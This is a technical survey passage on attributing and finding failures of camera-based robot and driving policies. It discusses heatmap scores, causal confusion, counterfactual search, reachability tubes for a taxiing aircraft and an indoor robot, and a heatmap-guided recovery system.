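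The study tested six driving policies on 246 scenes, at the recorded speed and at two higher ones. In 787 cases, the path planned with the pedestrian erased from the images would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. The pedestrian's presence caused the policy to plan a clear avoiding movement in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). Editing the images to look like night changed every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did, and made one policy plan to drive 37% faster. The plans cover only the next 2.5 seconds, so a policy that would have braked later could look worse in this test than on the road.

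### Deletion and insertion scores

Closed-loop tests take time, so researchers often compare heatmaps with a quicker measure. The deletion score, set out in *RISE* (2018), works on one image:

1. Run the network on the full image and record the output.
2. Blank out the brightest part of the heatmap and run the network again.
3. Continue in order of decreasing brightness until the whole image is blank.
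4. Plot the output against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the heatmap has marked the right parts, the output drops early and the area is small. Suppose an image has four parts: a person, their shadow, a wall and the floor. The table gives the probability of braking as these parts are removed, in a different order for each of two heatmaps.

| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
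|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, shadow, wall, floor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Floor, wall, person, shadow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.600 |

The first heatmap scores better. The insertion score reverses the process, starting from a blank image and first adding the parts that are brightest in the heatmap. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a larger area under the curve is better for insertion.

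Both scores depend on how the network responds to images that no camera would produce. If a black patch replaces the person in a street scene, a policy might brake harder or stop responding to anything. Blurring the region or filling it with grey instead changes the scores, so they are comparable only when everyone uses the same filling. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. A heatmap can therefore score well even if it finds one important object and ranks everything else badly.

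### Randomised-network checks

Another quick check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again. The random network has learned nothing about pedestrians or signals. If its heatmap looks much like the original, the method is mostly highlighting features of the image, such as edges, and the original heatmap isn't evidence of what the network learned. Researchers can also randomise one layer at a time to find which layers the heatmap depends on.

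A heatmap that changes meets a minimum requirement, because it depends on the trained network in some way, but it may still mark the wrong object. The check also can't detect the error in the Breakout example, where people read too much into a heatmap that may have been accurate.

### Causal confusion

A policy trained by imitation may rely on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of the approach. In a simple example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup from the bowl's position, and then fail when somebody moves the bowl.

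Suppose that in every recording from a campus, the driver slows down for people, and the people are always on striped crossings. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to slow down for either the people or the stripes.

| Scene | In the recordings? | Policy that slows for people | Policy that slows for stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on stripes | Yes | Slows | Slows |
| Neither | Yes | Drives on | Drives on |
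| Stripes only | No | Drives on | Slows |
| Person only | No | Slows | Drives on |

Both policies match the driver perfectly on recorded data, including recordings held back from training. They differ only in the last two rows, and the difference in the last row is the dangerous one. Engineers have to create the scenes in those two rows by adding or removing a person or the stripes.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* gives evidence that this blindness affects real measurements. A standard score for driving policies is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Erasing the pedestrians changed this score by at most 0.07 metres for any of the six policies, so the score was almost the same whether or not a policy could detect the person in front of it.

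*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the policy's own previous action. If a driver switches between stopping and going ten times in a recording of 1,000 commands, a policy that repeats the previous command is right 99% of the time. In operation, though, it would never stop for anyone once it was moving. An engineer can test for this by changing only the record of the previous command and keeping the camera image fixed. If the robot's choice changes from "go" to "stop" when the image shows an empty pavement ahead, the policy is copying the previous command.

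Collecting more data of the same kind won't help in the crossing example, because every new recording contains the same coincidence. The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, as summarised in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), first trains policies for many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then uses targeted interventions to find the right assumption. Ten possible inputs already give 1,024 subsets to consider. The method also assumes that software can split an image into separate, meaningful factors, and it had been validated only in fairly simple artificial settings.

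*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses an easier intervention, varying the situation in which each demonstration begins. This helps the method find misleading inputs and hide them from the policy. On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm, the resulting policy performed almost as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. Starting some campus recordings with people away from the crossings would similarly break the coincidence between people and crossings.

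*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes leaving the trained planner unchanged and using physics to decide which inputs should affect it. A person on a collision course clearly should affect it. Physics is less useful for deciding whether a queue should, because a robot goes round a queue out of politeness.

### Searching for the smallest change that alters the action

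Instead of choosing what to change by hand, the engineer can use software to run a counterfactual search. Given an observation *s* and the policy's action *a*, the search looks for an observation *s*′ that is as close as possible to *s* but leads to a different action *a*′. If a robot drove on when it should have braked, the search would look for the smallest change to the observation that makes the robot brake.

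Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, use a heatmap to narrow the search. Their generator network takes the four most recent images, a heatmap and the desired action, and produces four altered images. Training balances several penalties, of which three matter most:

- −log π(*a*′ | *s*′), which is large when the altered images don't lead the policy to choose the desired action
- |(*s* − *s*′) × (1 − *m*)|, where *m* is the heatmap's brightness between 0 and 1, so that changing a dark region costs more than changing a bright one
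- a penalty from a second network, which learns to tell altered images from real ones and so pushes the generator towards realistic scenes

Samadi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent in two simulated driving tasks and three Atari games. They measured how often the altered images produced the desired action:

| Task | Success rate across the three agents |
|---|---|
| Motorway | 99–100% |
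| Roundabout | 60–100% |
| Pong | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 39–43% |

Some of the motorway examples are easy to interpret. The search added a car in front of one agent, which changed its choice from keeping its lane to moving right. It surrounded another agent with cars in all lanes, which changed its choice from speeding up to slowing down. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the second agent's policy is rational, but they judged this by looking at generated images, which is close to what Atrey and colleagues criticised. Placing simulated cars in the same positions and rerunning the drive would test their conclusion.

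The changes were also larger than the method's name suggests. On the motorway they altered 49–58% of the pixels, though an earlier method by Olson and colleagues altered about 89–99%. The heatmap helped, since removing both heatmap-related penalties for one motorway agent lowered the success rate from 100% to 77% and raised the share of altered pixels from 58% to 78%.

SAFE-RL depends on the heatmap being roughly right and on the altered images being realistic enough for the policy's response to be meaningful. If the heatmap doesn't highlight the billboard, the penalty steers the search away from it, and the software will change the action in some other way. The heatmap method also requires access to the policy's trained weights. Finally, a change can alter the action without involving the original cause. For example, a robot that hit a pedestrian might have braked if a wall had appeared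 in front of it, but the lack of a wall hardly explains the collision.

### A causal model of how people judge a robot

Some failures, such as the hesitation at the airport, lie in how people perceive a robot. To trace them, we need to know which part of the robot's movement led to the bad impression. An ordinary predictor isn't enough, because it might predict higher competence ratings from people who stand close to a robot, even though moving people closer wouldn't necessarily improve their opinion.

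Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, used a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with a table of probabilities for each effect given its direct causes. With Pa(*X*ᵢ) as the direct causes of variable *X*ᵢ, the probability of any complete set of values is

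*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = Π *P*(*X*ᵢ | Pa(*X*ᵢ)).

The data came from 60 people who followed a simulated robot through a virtual-reality warehouse. Each of the 2,964 samples covers eight seconds of movement and ends with a rating of the robot's competence from 1 to 5. The researchers treated ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. They drew the arrows themselves and estimated only the probabilities from the data.

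In their diagram, four things affect perceived competence: the robot's progress towards the goal, how its heading changed, its total amount of turning and its initial angle to the goal. The network predicted high and low ratings for people who weren't in its training data with an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.73 for the best earlier model. That lead is small given that scores varied by about 0.1 from person to person.

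When the network predicts a low rating, a search changes one of the four variables by one step at a time until it reaches a combination whose probability of a high rating is above 90%. The variables have 10, 11, 4 and 4 possible values, so there are 1,760 combinations and, on average, fewer than two samples for each. Diehl and colleagues therefore accept only combinations that occur more than five times in the data.

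Eighty people then watched animations of the original and altered movements, viewed from above. In ten scenes where the network had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59, or 83%. In ten scenes where it had wrongly predicted a low rating, the average rose from 2.69 to 3.42, or 27%. These raters were guessing how the person following the robot would feel. The follower in the animation also kept to the recorded path instead of reacting to the robot's new movement.

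A causal network gives correct advice only if it includes every common cause of the movement and the rating. Diehl and colleagues left out walls and pedestrians to keep the model small, and acknowledge that this violates this condition. Suppose the robot turns away from its goal because a pedestrian is in the way, and the person following it is annoyed by the crowded aisle. The network doesn't include the pedestrian, so it attributes the low rating to the turn and suggests driving straight ahead. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered path led towards a wall. Diehl and colleagues propose passing the suggestions through a motion planner that takes obstacles and pedestrians into account.

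## Searching a simulator for inputs that lead to failure

Once engineers know why an agent failed, they can search a simulator for other situations in which it fails, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Researchers call this falsification because each failure found refutes the claim that the agent is safe.

The simplest approach is to run many simulated drives and see which go wrong. Chakraborty and Bansal instead compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the agent reaches an undesired state within a given time.

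### Searching states instead of images

Engineers want to find the images that lead to failure, but there are far too many possible images to search. The aircraft's camera image is 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers. Nearly all combinations of those numbers look like static, and no camera would produce them.

The aircraft's state is only three numbers: its distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. In a fixed environment *E*, each state *x* gives one image, *S*(*x*, *E*). Searching the states therefore covers every image the aircraft could encounter on that runway at that time of day.

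The camera and the policy together then act as a single function from states to movements:

*u* = π(*S*(*x*, *E*)) = π̂(*x*).

π̂ has no known formula, but a simulator can compute its value at any chosen state. If the policy has a memory, the state must also include the contents of that memory.

### Computing the tube

For the aircraft, the method goes as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the states. Chakraborty and Bansal used 101 values for each of the three numbers, which makes 1,030,301 states. Neighbouring states are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading.
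2. Render the camera image at each state with a flight simulator.
3. Give each image to the policy and store the steering command.
4. Use the stored commands to calculate a value *V* for each state.
5. Take the states where *V* is zero or less. These form the tube.
6. Collect the images from those states and look for what they have in common.

The fourth step needs a safety margin *l*(*x*), which is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. The aircraft leaves the runway when it is 10 metres from the centreline, so its margin is 10 metres minus its current distance. The value is the smallest margin during the rest of the run, from time *t* to the end time *T*:

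*V*(*x*, *t*) = min *l*(*x*(τ)), for τ between *t* and *T*.

If the aircraft drifts out to 8 metres and comes back, *V* is 2. If it reaches 10.5 metres, *V* is −0.5 and the starting state is in the tube.

Simulating a full run from every state would repeat a lot of work, because many runs pass through the same places. The solver instead starts at the end time, when *V* equals *l*, and works backwards in small steps of length Δ:

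*V*(*x*, *t*) = min( *l*(*x*), *V*(*x*′, *t* + Δ) ).

Here *x*′ is the state that the stored command leads to. It usually falls between grid points, so the solver estimates its value from the neighbouring ones. In continuous time, this rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which is why researchers call the approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, π̂(*x*)), *l*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *t*) } = 0,

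where *f* is the rate at which the state changes. If the agent's closest approach to danger is still to come, *V* stays constant along its path and the first term is zero. If the agent is at its closest now, *V* equals the current margin and the second term is zero.

### Six cells and a person

Suppose a corridor has six cells and a person is standing in cell 6. A robot moves one cell towards the person at each step unless its policy stops it, which happens only in cell 3. The margin is the number of cells between the robot and the person's cell. The table also shows what happens if an engineer corrects the policy by adding a stop in either cell 5 or cell 4.

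| Cell | Margin | *V*, original policy | *V*, cell 5 corrected | *V*, cell 4 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tube | | {4, 5, 6} | {6} | {5, 6} |

With the original policy, a robot in cell 4 drives to cell 5 and then into the person. Correcting the policy in cell 5 prevents the collision from both starting cells, but correcting it only in cell 4 does not, because a robot that starts in cell 5 still hits the person.

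The policy doesn't necessarily misread every image from inside the tube. The image from cell 4 is among the failure images, even though driving on from there is harmless if the robot stops in cell 5. Cell 6 is in the tube whatever the policy does, because the robot has already reached the person there.

The tube also doesn't show how often the robot will fail. A robot that starts in cell 1 stops in cell 3 and never reaches the dangerous cells.

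To find out which failures involve perception, Chakraborty and Bansal compute a second tube for an ideal aircraft whose network always estimates the state perfectly. If a state is in both tubes, the aircraft would leave the runway even with perfect perception, for example because it starts too close to the edge and points outwards. If a state is only in the first tube, the aircraft leaves the runway only because of perception errors somewhere along the run.

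An investigator could then narrow down where those errors were by repeating the correction from the six cells, replacing the stored commands in one group of states with the ideal ones and solving for *V* again. This needs no new images and should be quick. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, solved a grid of the same size for the same kind of aircraft in two seconds or less.

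### What the aircraft's tube revealed

The ideal aircraft's tube was symmetrical about the centreline, but the real aircraft's was larger on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute this to the camera, which was on the right wing and had a better view of the runway when the aircraft was on the left. The real aircraft's tube was also much larger near both edges. When the aircraft was near an edge and pointed away from the centreline, its camera image contained little of the runway and the network's estimates were poor.

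The tube's shape led the researchers to the painted strip described in the first section. For starting points 110 metres along the runway, one corner of the tube was unusually large. The researchers simulated a run from a state in that corner and noticed the strip in the images. When they covered the strip, the run from that starting point no longer failed.

They also compared the morning tube with a night-time one and found that this corner was smaller at night. To check whether the strip's brightness was responsible, they pasted the morning version of the strip into the night image in varying proportions, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The error in the estimated position was smaller when the strip was darker. This is good evidence about the network's estimate for that one image, and the covering test shows that the strip also affected the whole run.

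### What the indoor robot got wrong

The indoor robot's state has five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the robot's reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which it reaches its goal without hitting anything. All states outside the tube count as unsafe. In principle, these include states from which the robot gets stuck without a collision, which would be useful for studying robots that freeze.

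They simulated runs from some of the unsafe states and found several kinds of collision:

- **Table corners.** The robot turned too little, as it did with the chairs in the first section.
- **Narrow gaps.** The robot headed between a chair and a table, and between a stack of chairs and a wall, where its 40-centimetre-wide base couldn't fit. It was also unreliable in some gaps that were wide enough.
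- **A glass door.** The door had only a low wooden frame, and the floor was visible through the glass. The network picked a target point beyond it.
- **A plain wall.** This was the wall that the researchers recoloured, as the first section described.

Some of these explanations have better evidence than others. Recolouring the wall changed only one property of the scene, but starting the robot further from the chairs changed both its view and its room to turn, so that test can't separate the two. The explanations for the gaps and the glass door come from looking at the images. The researchers suggest that a depth sensor might help with the gaps, and testing the robot with one would show whether they are right.

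### Computing time and random testing

Chakraborty and Bansal compared the time their method took with an estimate for simulating a run from every state on the grid:

| System | States on the grid | Time to compute the tube | Estimated time to simulate every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | About 1 million | 6.5 hours | 67.5 days |
| Indoor robot | About 24 million | 6.5 days | 11,000 days |

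The estimate of 67.5 days for the aircraft assumes 6 seconds per run, which implies about 970,000 runs, close to the size of the grid. The paper gives the number of runs as about 100,000, which would take only a week, so the printed number is probably an error. The estimate for the indoor robot is extrapolated from ten runs of about 40 seconds each.

Most of the saving comes from rendering only one image per state. A simulated run needs a new image at every step, even in places that earlier runs passed through. For the indoor robot, rendering the images and querying the network still took 6 of the 6.5 days.

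Simulating every state is a weak baseline, though, because finding a failure doesn't require it. With random starting points, Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 runs to find one failure caused by the runway marking, which takes less than 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. If one run in 145 fails this way, 433 random runs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure in about 43 minutes. Random testing would therefore probably have found the marking failure hours before the tube was ready.

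The marking failure would have been harder to recognise among the many failures from random testing, however, because somebody would have had to notice the painted strip in one of them. The tube put neighbouring failures together, so the strip's effect showed up as an odd bulge. Random testing also becomes impractical for rare failures. If one start in a million fails, a 95% chance of finding a failure requires about three million runs, or 208 days. A grid can also miss such a failure if the dangerous region fits between the grid points.

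A sensible compromise is to sample at random first and save the computationally intensive analysis for what remains. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the starting states into cells and samples each one densely, which finds most of the failing runs. It then applies forward and backward reachability analysis to the cells still undecided.

Engineers can find common failures around people by running random simulations, without a targeted search. *TASC* (2026) tests a learned policy for service robots in random simulated crowds. The robot hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people, 8.6% with seven and 17.4% with ten. With seven people, about one episode in twelve would give engineers a collision to study.

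### Adversarial search

Adversarial search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It looks for a starting state, or movements by other people and vehicles, that make the smallest safety margin in a run as low as possible. It can stop as soon as it finds one run where the margin reaches zero, whereas computing a tube requires finding the smallest margin for every state.

The other road users can also be learned agents. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the agents around a simulated car to make its driving policy fail, then trains a more robust driving policy against them.

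This approach can easily produce useless failures when it is applied to pedestrians. In the earlier braking example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needed half a metre to stop. If a simulated pedestrian jumps out 30 centimetres in front of it, engineers learn nothing about the policy from the collision. They can limit the pedestrians to realistic speeds and turns, and discard any collision that even a competent policy couldn't have avoided. An adversary may also keep finding the same weakness, because it gets no extra reward for finding a different one.

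*SocRATES* (2024), which generates test scenes for social navigation, uses a milder form of control. It adjusts when the simulated pedestrians arrive so that they meet the robot at the intended place. For a tester studying encounters in a doorway, this avoids many runs in which the person has left before the robot arrives.

### Neural reachable tubes

A grid grows quickly as engineers add conditions such as weather. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid solver with a neural network that estimates *V* from the state, the environment and the time. Training adjusts the network until its estimates come close to satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states and match the safety margin at the end time, so it doesn't need examples of correct values. The researchers call the result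 a neural reachable tube.

They applied the method to the taxiing aircraft on five runways, in the morning, in the evening and at night, with clear and overcast skies. Each runway needed its own network, because training a single network on all five was unstable. Computing a tube took about 15 hours, including two hours of training. They estimated that a grid would take about 19 hours and simulated runs about 70 days. The saving over a grid is modest here, but they expect it to grow for systems with more state variables.

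The new tubes reproduced the earlier findings about the runway edges and the painted strip. The aircraft's own shadow in the evening hardly changed the tube, and neither did clouds. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the result for clouds to a step that averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network, which makes clear and overcast images look similar.

They then compared the tube with simpler ways of deciding which images are dangerous. One flagged every image where the network's estimate was far from the truth. This method flagged some states from which the aircraft still completed its run, presumably because it corrected the error later. It also missed states where the error was small but the aircraft later left the runway. Changing the threshold for a large error didn't solve the problem.

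Another approach was to train five versions of the network and flag images on which they disagreed, but in some dangerous states all five gave the same wrong answer. Both results support the first section's point that an error's effect depends on where the agent is and what happens next.

Chakraborty and colleagues used the failures they found to train a classifier to recognise failure images, with labels taken from the tube. In evening scenes, which it hadn't trained on, it recognised 98% of failure images on average. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes. When they combined the classifier with a fallback that slowed the aircraft after each alarm, the unsafe share of the states fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. The next section covers this kind of recovery.

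They also retrained the aircraft's network with failure images from one runway, labelled with the true positions. The tube shrank by 20%. On a different runway, the average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 runs, but some states that had been safe became unsafe. The aircraft still failed where a second runway joined from the right, which the added images didn't show.

The improvement suggests that gaps in the training data contributed to the failures. But extra images of any kind might have helped, so a stronger test would be to retrain another copy of the network with the same number of randomly chosen images.

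### Worst-case perception errors

Lin and colleagues' method does not use images. It assumes that the agent's estimate of its state can be wrong by up to a certain amount, and that at each moment the error takes the most harmful value. The tube then contains every state from which some sequence of such errors leads to failure.

For the taxiing aircraft, they measured the network's errors on test images and set the limit to cover a chosen share of them. An aircraft starting on the centreline was safe with limits covering up to 99.68% of the errors. This result doesn't cover the largest errors, which might include any caused by something like the painted strip.

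Their second example, a simulated moon rover that steers around fixed obstacles in the dark, gives the best evidence against relying on random testing. While the rover's headlights are off, the possible error in its estimated position grows by 10 centimetres per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state with random errors, but these runs missed many unsafe states in the tube. The results hardly changed after the first thousand runs, so adding more would probably not have helped.

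Random errors tend to cancel out, but a collision may need a long series of errors in the same direction. If each error is equally likely to go left or right, the chance of twenty in a row to the left is about one in a million.

The comparison used a conventional planner. Lin and colleagues also computed tubes for a neural network that imitated this planner. These tubes were larger, partly because the network imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the software could only put loose limits on the network's outputs. Some states in these tubes may therefore be safe.

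This approach is less useful for attribution because it produces a harmful sequence of errors but not the camera images that would cause them. An engineer would learn that the rover hits a rock if its position estimate is half a metre too far left, but not which shadow might cause that error.

### Why moving people are difficult

Both of Chakraborty and Bansal's original examples use static scenes. Adding one pedestrian adds four numbers to the state, two for position and two for velocity. With 21 values for each, the grid becomes 21⁴ = 194,481 times larger. Rendering the images for the indoor robot took six days, so at the same speed it would take about 3,200 years with one pedestrian.

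A network such as the one in the 2024 paper avoids the grid, but the engineer still has to decide how people move. One option is to assume the worst, as *CN-CBF* (2026) does for robot navigation in dynamic environments. It defines the tube with an adversarial input that pushes the system towards failure while the robot's control tries to prevent it. If the adversarial input is a pedestrian's movement, the tube contains the states from which a determined pedestrian could force a collision whatever the robot did. In a crowd, that could be almost every state, because a person can walk into a slow robot. The tube also describes what is physically possible, so it doesn't show where a particular policy goes wrong.

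Another difficulty is that the tube has to be recomputed whenever the surroundings change. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) trained a network to estimate the solution for new arrangements of obstacles, fast enough to update it while a simulated robot was driving. This could help when the scene changes, but a pedestrian who steps aside for the robot is more complicated than an obstacle in a new place.

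No published search appears to have computed such a tube for a camera-based policy among moving people, so engineers still rely mainly on random and adversarial tests, whose results depend on how the simulated people behave.

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), policies trained among simulated people who avoided the robot rarely collided when tested with similar people, but nearly half of the tests ended in collisions when the people didn't react to the robot. A search using only pedestrians who avoid the robot would have missed most of those failures. Policies trained among people who ignored the robot had few collisions in either test.

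Whether pedestrians are in a hurry can also change which navigation program does better. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three hand-written programs in the same simulated scenes. They had a language model play 202 different people and answer questions about meeting a robot, then used the answers to set the pedestrians' walking speeds, reaction times and preferred distances. They repeated this with the same people facing a deadline. The deadline reversed 22.4% of the comparisons based on average delay to pedestrians and 8.6% of those based on the robot's own travel time.

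Tan and colleagues didn't calibrate these pedestrians against real encounters, so the percentages don't predict what would happen on a street. They still give a good reason to repeat a search with several kinds of pedestrian, because the program that delays unhurried people least may not be the best one at rush hour.

A simulator can run fast enough for a large search when the policy receives positions instead of images. The simulator in which Wang and colleagues replay recorded pedestrians runs about 1,000 steps per second. An episode of 180 steps takes about 0.18 seconds, so a million episodes would take roughly 50 hours. Replacing the recordings with a learned model of pedestrians who react to the robot reduced the speed to about 800 steps per second. Testing a camera-based policy takes longer because the simulator also has to render the people. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) is one recent attempt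 to generate realistic crowds for testing robots.

### Simulated images and the work of reading them

The aircraft's network was trained on images from the same flight simulator that Chakraborty and Bansal used for the search, so a real runway might cause errors that the search could not find. Some simulated failures may also not occur in reality, possibly including the collision with the glass door, because real glass varies so much in appearance. Engineers can check by restaging a few of the failures with a real robot.

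Some researchers replace the simulator with a learned model that generates the camera image for any state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this for policies that turn images directly into movements. Its safety guarantees apply to the policy combined with the learned model, not to the real system. According to the paper, the model may also perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, which are both common on a city pavement.

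Even with perfect images, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. If a quarter of the states on a million-point grid are in the tube, that means examining 250,000 images. Chakraborty and Bansal chose a few states where the tube had an unexpected shape and examined the images from those runs. This led them to the runway marking, but a cause that slightly affects many scattered states might not noticeably change the tube's shape.

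They suggest using software to sort the images into groups. The 2024 classifier does part of this, because it learned to flag images with misleading runway markings without being told to look for them. But it outputs only a probability of failure, so Chakraborty and colleagues still had to look at the flagged images to recognise the markings. Any pattern that people find this way still needs the kind of test described in the previous section.

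## Using attributions for recovery and repair

An attribution can help a robot get out of an unsafe situation while it is still driving (recovery), and it can help engineers decide afterwards what to change in the policy (repair). During recovery, the robot has no time to test whether the attribution is correct, so it has to act on a heatmap that may be wrong.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) is a recovery system built around Grad-CAM heatmaps for robots that steer by camera. Wang, Loo and Hsu trained its policies on 30 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot along clear paths, so the networks had no examples of failure to learn from. InFeR instead measures how unlike the training data each new image is, and steers away from the part that seems most unfamiliar.

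### The novelty score

An ordinary policy network turns each image into a list of internal values and uses them to choose a movement. InFeR adds two small layers that turn each value into a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and spread σ. It then retrains the whole policy from scratch to minimise

imitation error + β × KL,

where β sets how much the second term counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the bell curves are from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and spread 1:

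KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

Every detail the network keeps from an image moves the curves away from the standard curve and adds to the penalty. The network therefore tends to keep only what helps it copy the human driver, which is the compression the method is designed to produce.

After training, familiar images should stay fairly close to the standard Gaussian, while unfamiliar ones are likely to land further away. Suppose the model has only two internal values, both with spread 1. An image of a familiar corridor with means 0.1 and −0.2 scores 0.025, while an image half filled by a person's leg, with means 3 and −2, scores 6.5. Some unfamiliar images may still get low scores.

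### Setting the threshold

The software also needs a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recordings of successful runs, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, sets its threshold at the highest score in any of 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run is of the same kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of setting off a false alarm.

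InFeR's version lets the threshold vary over time:

1. Set aside some of the recorded drives and cut them into segments of equal length.
2. Use some of the segments to calculate the average score at each time step, μₜ.
3. In each remaining segment, find the largest amount by which the score rises above that average.
4. Choose a width *w* that is at least as large as a share 1 − α of those amounts.
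5. When the robot is driving, raise an alarm if the score exceeds μₜ + *w*.

The false-alarm rate α applies to whole segments. If a segment lasts ten seconds and α is 5%, a robot on familiar ground would have about 18 false alarms an hour. The threshold also puts no limit on how many failures the robot misses.

The guarantee requires new segments to be interchangeable with the calibration segments. Wang and colleagues argue that their segments meet this condition because they don't overlap and the software scores each one separately. This seems optimistic, since segments from one drive share a building and lighting, and a later drive may differ in both. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that thresholds from familiar runs worked well in simulation, even after a bump to the camera. On real robots in unfamiliar conditions, setting the threshold separately for each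 environment helped, but this requires collecting successful runs in each environment first.

### From heatmap to movement

When the score crosses the threshold, InFeR applies Grad-CAM to the score itself, using the formula from the section on heatmaps. It divides the heatmap into left, centre and right thirds, adds up the brightness in each, and marks a third as unfamiliar if the total is high enough. The recovery rule is short:

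- If the right third is unfamiliar, turn left.
- If the left third is unfamiliar, turn right.
- Otherwise, back up by replaying the most recent movements in reverse.
- If the alarm persists after a set number of attempts, stop and call for help.

In one trial, a pedestrian passed close in front of the robot, which backed up briefly. The heatmap then marked the pedestrian on the right, and the robot turned left and carried on.

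Backing up could be dangerous on a busy pavement because somebody may have walked into the space the robot left a few seconds earlier, as Trudy Perez did behind the Starship robot in Arizona. The rule doesn't check for people behind the robot.

### The trials

The first test of detection used 180 recorded ten-second drives. Half were normal. In the other half, at the eight-second mark, the camera image went black, the path was blocked, or a moving obstacle appeared at close range. InFeR's better version detected these failures more reliably than the standard novelty detectors, although chairs and tables sometimes triggered early alarms.

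In these drives, detectors trained only on images noticed failures about as well as InFeR's weaker version but were worse at locating them. In front of a closed door, one detector's heatmap highlighted the texture of the floor, while InFeR's highlighted the door. InFeR was also trained to copy the driver's movements, and this probably taught it which parts of a scene matter for driving.

The researchers then ran 20 trials per failure type on Spot, the four-legged robot. For comparison, they tested a version that used the same alarm but chose its corrective movements at random. They counted a trial as handled if the robot recovered by itself or called for help when it couldn't.

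| Failure | Detected | Handled with the heatmap | Handled with random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera image | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 of 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Local dead spot | 20 of 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Sudden close obstacle | 18 of 20 | 17 | 11 |

A local dead spot is a cluttered place that the robot can escape with a few good movements. The success rate there was 75% with the heatmap and 55% without it, but a difference of four trials in 20 could easily be due to chance. The result for sudden obstacles is stronger. Of the 18 that the robot detected, it handled 17 with the heatmap and 11 without, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

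InFeR also guided the robot along a 300-metre route from a cluttered indoor plaza through a park, without human help. On the way, the robot recovered from getting stuck in clutter and in a corner, and from heading for a type of railing absent from its training data. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often InFeR would succeed.

Retraining the policy could have made its ordinary driving worse. Its success rate stayed at 90% on one standard task but fell from 90% to 80% on another.

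### A useful direction is not a cause

The comparison with random movements is good evidence that the heatmap helps choose a direction, because both versions used the same alarm. It is much weaker evidence that the heatmap shows what caused the trouble. If a pedestrian steps in from the right and the brightest area is their shadow or a shiny poster behind them, the right third still lights up, the robot still turns left, and the trial counts as a success.

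The heatmap also explains the novelty score rather than the policy's chosen movement, so finding the cause of the movement would still take the kind of test described earlier. It would be useful to compare InFeR with a simple rule that turns away from the nearest object in a depth image. If the rule did equally well, the heatmap would add little to ordinary obstacle avoidance.

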